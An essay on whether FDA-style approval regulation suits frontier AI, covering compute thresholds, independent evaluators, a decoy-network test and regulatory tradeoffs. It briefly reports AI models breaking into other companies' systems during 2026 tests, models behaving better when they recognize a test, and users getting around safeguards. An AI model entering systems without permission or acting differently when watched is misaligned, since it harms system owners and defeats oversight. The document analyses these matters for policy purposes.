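Daniel Carpenter, who has spent much of his career studying how the FDA came to control medicines, has doubts about copying its approach for AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes a further step, such as selling a product, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. A system needs both the tests and the veto to qualify. If a company has to run tests but can ignore the results, it is only under a disclosure law. A city that limits the number of taxi licenses has a veto, but the limit doesn't show who drives safely.

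The FDA's power to approve drugs and its power to set rules for trials reinforce each other. Companies follow its trial rules because they need its approval to sell the drug. They also test more than they otherwise would, because the agency asks for more proof than they would need to convince themselves. A drug company earns the most from its newest, patented products, so it wants to stay on good terms with the officials who will judge the next one. AI developers also depend on releasing new models, so they would probably have the same incentive.

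Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that let the system work for drugs. The regulator can identify the product and the firms that make it. Tests can measure the risk, and the regulator can see that firms are running them. Companies would find it hard to develop and sell a new drug in secret. The structure of the industry, and the professions around it, make all of this easier. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell doubted that frontier AI met these conditions but thought it might one day.

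### What would the agency approve?

Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients. Copies of a model's weights are also identical, and more reliably so than pills, since a factory can spoil a batch. But few people use the weights alone. The developer adds instructions and filters, a customer connects the model to email or a payment system, and either may train it further. Each change can make the model more or less dangerous, and Carpenter and Ezell see no obvious point at which it becomes a new product.

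Requiring approval for every change would delay fixes for security holes, but requiring none would let a company win approval for a safer version and then sell a riskier one. The toy law requires a new test after any material change. That is probably the right approach here too, but someone would have to decide what "material" means for software.

Publishing a model's weights makes the problem worse, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to drop its safeguards. Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo on December 1, 2026, according to The Rundown AI. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds the same gap in OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law. The proposal relies on incident reports from developers, but a developer cannot see how people use a model once its weights are public. An agency could still review an open model, but it would have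 to judge the most dangerous version that a user could easily make. Kolcraft could not track down most of its cribs, and nobody could retrieve a file that thousands of people had copied, so the agency would get only one chance.

### The computation threshold

Legislators have mostly used the number of calculations that went into training a model as a threshold, instead of defining what makes a model dangerous. The three state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, and Europe presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵.

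On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The state laws count later fine-tuning as well as the original training, but these models still fall below the laws' threshold. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic has clarified that its figure already includes the later stages.

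So California does not require a transparency report for some of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic is still subject to the rest of the law if it has trained even one larger model, and a reply to the forum post notes that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above the threshold. But a competitor that had never trained a model that large could match Anthropic's smaller models without being subject to the law at all.

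Lowering the threshold would help for a while. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Adopting the European figure of 10²⁵ would therefore keep models of that ability covered for about two more years, or 15 months if methods improved sixfold a year. Each reduction would also subject more models that pose no danger to the rules.

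Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training computation, but only for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capability. LawAI similarly told California's expert group that computation is an excellent first filter and recommended testing capability as well. A cheap screening test for every model above 10²⁵, followed by a full review of those that score high, seems better than any single number.

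Another possible yardstick is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that each company set limits partly by this measure, and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how well they break into computers.

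### Five companies and very few inspectors

Frontier developers are easy to identify. Khan counts roughly five in the United States, far fewer firms than the FDA deals with. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in a concentrated industry, but they warn that cheaper training could let many smaller organizations enter, and that the company deploying a model may not be the one that built it.

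The FDA also relies on people it does not employ. Doctors control who gets a prescription, insurers mostly pay for listed products, and hospitals and universities run trials under their own professional rules. Frontier models have no equivalent. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that a mature system of independent evaluators does not exist yet. California will certify AI auditors, but its registry does not have to be fully working until January 1, 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

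Khan questions whether the country needs private evaluators. The federal government accredits private firms to assess cloud software because officials could not check so many products themselves. With only five AI developers, officials could do the work, which would avoid relying on evaluators paid by the companies they assess. This is a good argument, though the government would still have to hire specialists who can earn far more at those companies.

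### Can tests measure the danger?

Toxicologists have measured liver damage from drugs for decades. They can estimate its probability, and a trial with several thousand patients will usually reveal it if it is common. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of comparable measurements for catastrophic AI risks is perhaps the biggest obstacle to approval. They use the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give the odds, and add that with AI nobody may be able to complete the list. Financial stress tests before 2008 were incomplete in this way, since they left out a fall in house prices as bad as the one that came.

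Some tests of frontier models resemble drug trials. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a controlled test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in their success shows how much the model helps, although the test's value depends on how closely the simulation matches a real attack.

Tests of AI models lose their value over time, unlike the sled test for car seats. NHTSA can publish every detail of its test because a car seat cannot learn from them. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, had lost its value, according to the research group Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,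 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from METR, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. In the 2026 break-ins, by contrast, Anthropic's models mistook the real internet for a simulation.

### What can outsiders see?

A company cannot test a new drug on Americans without telling the FDA, but no government agency has a register of tests on frontier models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* conceded that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic said it would bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them about the same access as its own risk staff.

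For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had access to the data only because Anthropic agreed to give it. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster, so the public has to trust whoever saw the evidence. This doesn't rule out approval regulation, because the FDA also sees trade secrets that it cannot publish.

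Legal power over testing isn't enough without staff to use it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI has no comparable workforce.

Developing a model has been easier to see than testing it, because the largest training runs need enormous data centers, whose owners could report them. Jared Kaplan's figure weakens this check, because if a leading model needs less computation, more organizations can afford to develop one and it is easier to hide. backslashN called the news really bad for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power.

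### Three draft rules for one hazard

Computer break-ins are a good hazard for trying out different types of rule. A system's log can show whether a model entered without permission, so two inspectors should reach the same answer.

A test could put the model in a sealed network with one machine it may attack and 20 decoys, which look like other companies' systems and are off limits. In some runs, the model cannot finish its task without going through a decoy. The table shows how regulators of cars, toys and drugs might each use this test.

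| | Car-style performance standard | Toy-style third-party test | Drug-style approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs the test | The developer | An accredited laboratory | The developer, under a plan the agency has accepted |
| Threshold | No decoy entered in 30,000 runs | The same, repeated after any material change | The agency finds that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk |
| Evidence | A signed certificate, with logs kept for inspection | The laboratory's report | Full records from each stage, then incident reports after release |
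| If officials do nothing | The developer can release the model | The developer can release the model once the laboratory passes it | The model stays off the market |

The threshold is 30,000 runs because a model that enters a decoy once in every 10,000 runs has about a 5% chance of getting through that many without doing so. If a model enters no decoys in the test, the agency can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 1 in 10,000. At $5 a run, the test would cost $150,000, which any large developer could pay.

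But one in 10,000 may not be good enough. If customers gave the model a million similar jobs a day, it could still break into nearly 100 systems a day. Getting the limit down to one a day would take about 3 million clean runs, at a cost of $15 million. The threshold would also let some bad models through. Anthropic first reported break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, and a model that entered decoys at that rate would have a 28% chance of passing. (Its rate with decoys in every run would probably be higher, since most of Anthropic's runs presumably gave the models no chance to reach the internet.)

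Under a car-style standard, developers would need to know the test to certify their models. But if the agency published all its scenarios, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or not. The agency could instead publish the scoring rules and a set of sample networks, and keep the networks for its own checks secret. It would then buy access to the released model and test it, as NHTSA does with cars it buys from dealers. A model could fail that test even if its developer had certified it honestly, so the law would need something like the due care defense that carmakers have.

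A bigger weakness is that a standard applied only at release might not have prevented any of the 2026 break-ins, which happened during tests. Unlike a new car in a crash laboratory, a model with an internet connection can hurt the public while it is being tested.

One advantage of a toy-style test is that someone other than the developer produces the evidence. But the testing laboratory would need the model without its safeguards to find out what it does if a user gets around them, so the laboratory would hold the most dangerous version. An outside tester's setup played a part in the 2026 break-ins, so a rule would have to hold testing laboratories to security requirements as strict as those for developers.

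Developers might also shop around for a lenient laboratory. Anthropic's framework suggests that the government rate evaluators, assign the best of them to developers at random, and perhaps pay them from a common industry fund. Toy makers hire their own laboratories, so this system would be stricter. Random assignment would also need several good laboratories.

Of the three drafts, only drug-style approval would also cover the developer's own early testing, if it copied the phases of a drug trial. The developer would first test the model on a sealed network. If the model stayed away from the decoys, the agency could allow a monitored connection to a short list of real sites, and then a release to a few hundred vetted customers. The agency would also need to hear about later incidents that hurt nobody, which California's law mostly does not require developers to report. *The Frontier Act* (U.S.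 House of Representatives, 2026) would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical incident, even if nobody was hurt.

Approval breaks down if nobody has agreed on the threshold. In June 2026 the government objected to Anthropic's Fable 5 because users could get around its safeguards, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The two sides started working on a common method for judging such flaws only after the government had in effect vetoed the model, and the company's models were still offline in late June.

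OpenAI's proposal has the opposite weakness. CAISI, the federal testing center, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation ran late. Khan points out that the rule would therefore be weakest when the agency was busiest. The 1938 drug law had a similar deadline, but it let officials refuse an application. Khan suggests a limited extension for late evaluations instead, and says CAISI would struggle to keep up on the roughly $100 million a year implied by a draft House bill, mainly because experts are expensive.

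For break-ins, the best rule available now would probably combine a design standard that requires developers to seal off the early tests with the decoy test, which an outside laboratory or CAISI would run before release. Neither requires an official to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. A company could start on both while the government works out how to judge the harder cases.

### Regulating the plan

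*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, describes rules that require each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them, follow the plan and keep records. This approach can help when a government doesn't know which features would produce the result it wants. It suits industries in which firms differ too much for one design standard and outcomes are too hard to measure for a performance standard.

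Food safety is the usual example of management-based rules. A design standard might specify the oven a meat plant uses, and a performance standard might limit the bacteria in its meat. Under management-based rules, the plant works out where contamination could happen and chooses steps to prevent it, such as cooking. It then sets a limit for each step, such as a minimum temperature, and keeps records to show that it stayed within the limits.

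AI developers' safety frameworks are similar documents. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers name in advance the abilities that would be too dangerous without enough safeguards, such as helping a beginner build a biological weapon. Developers also explain how and when they will test for those abilities and how the results will affect release decisions. The state laws made this practice a legal requirement for large companies.

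A plan to prevent an AI catastrophe is harder to check than a food safety plan. A food inspector knows what temperature kills salmonella, so a bad plan is easy to spot, and the government can also test the meat. Nobody has such a reference point for AI. The closest thing to an inspection so far is METR's review of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers the danger of AI automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. It considered a survey of how people used the models weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not made public.

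A review like this is very useful, but a state could do little with it because the laws punish a company for breaking its own framework or making misleading statements, not for weak reasoning. A state could fix this without writing technical standards, by requiring developers to answer an outside reviewer's objections in public before the next release.

Legislatures have also been willing to require plans of this kind. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Such a law is useful because it makes careless companies do what careful ones already do, but it requires nothing new of the careful ones.

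### The dispute over an FDA for AI

*Safe before sale* (2023), written by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, makes a detailed case for borrowing from the FDA. It covers the whole system of oversight as well as the final decision on approval. Developers would have to prove that their models were safe, and regulators would get information throughout development and learn from it. The FDA became competent in this way. Frances Kelsey could see that Merrell's safety reports were thin because reading such reports was her job. A regulator that sees only what a company chooses to publish is unlikely to develop that skill.

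*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that approval suits applications better than the base models underneath them. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, so it knows which patients to study and what counts as success. A program that looks for tumors in X-rays also has a stated use and an error rate, but a general-purpose model has neither. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that the FDA had authorized more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024, which supports AI Now's point that approval can work for applications.

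AI Now is right about effectiveness, because nobody could run a trial to show that a general-purpose model "works". But AI Now's view leaves out hazards that come from the base model itself. The models that broke into other companies' systems were not part of a medical or banking product, so an agency that approved only applications would have had nothing to review. The decoy test can be run without a stated use, just as the FDA can find out whether a drug poisons the liver without knowing what the drug is for.

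Anthropic's chief executive has come to favor stricter rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) says he favored transparency laws in 2023 and 2024 because it was unclear what form the risks would take, and rules written too early might have missed them. By June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived. He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that failed high safety standards. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI systems that build better AI systems.

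His company's framework is more cautious. It lists the power to block a release as one of several options, and the agency could use that power only if a developer had skipped a required report or evaluation, the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own judgment of the risk, and might have to go to court first. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions by officials, but it would depend mostly on evaluators who mostly do not exist yet.

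Opponents of approval argue that delay would cost more than it saves. Whether they are right depends heavily on the size of the harm. If a new model is worth $20 million a day more to the public than the one it replaces, a 90-day approval process would cost $1.8 billion. A review certain to prevent $1 billion of damage, the amount the state laws treat as a catastrophe, would still lose money. Against a disaster costing $1 trillion, the review would pay for itself if it cut the chance by 0.18 percentage points. The economic case for approval therefore depends on very large harms, or on deaths, and on tests good enough to detect the danger.

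The objection to a waiting period is weaker in some ways than it looks. If every model waits 90 days, the public stays 90 days behind, and no American developer loses ground to another. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of drug approval is the testing that comes before the decision, and AI developers already do some of that testing. Waiting would do more harm if foreign developers did not have to wait, or if the delayed model could have helped defenders find security holes. A rule that applied only to public release would still let developers use the model internally, including to build the next one.

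Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they comply with every rule, although supporters and opponents of approval sometimes write as if it would replace lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but considers Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate.

Neither Carpenter and Ezell nor *Certified Safe* recommends simply copying the FDA today. *Certified Safe* favors seriously considering approval, but lists steps that governments should pursue before applying it to frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to learn from lighter rules, as the United States did between 1906 and 1962. They also recognize that this approach is flawed because the worst AI risks may leave conditions that are hard to escape. With drugs, Congress had 24 years to find the problems in the law it passed after the elixir killed 105 people.
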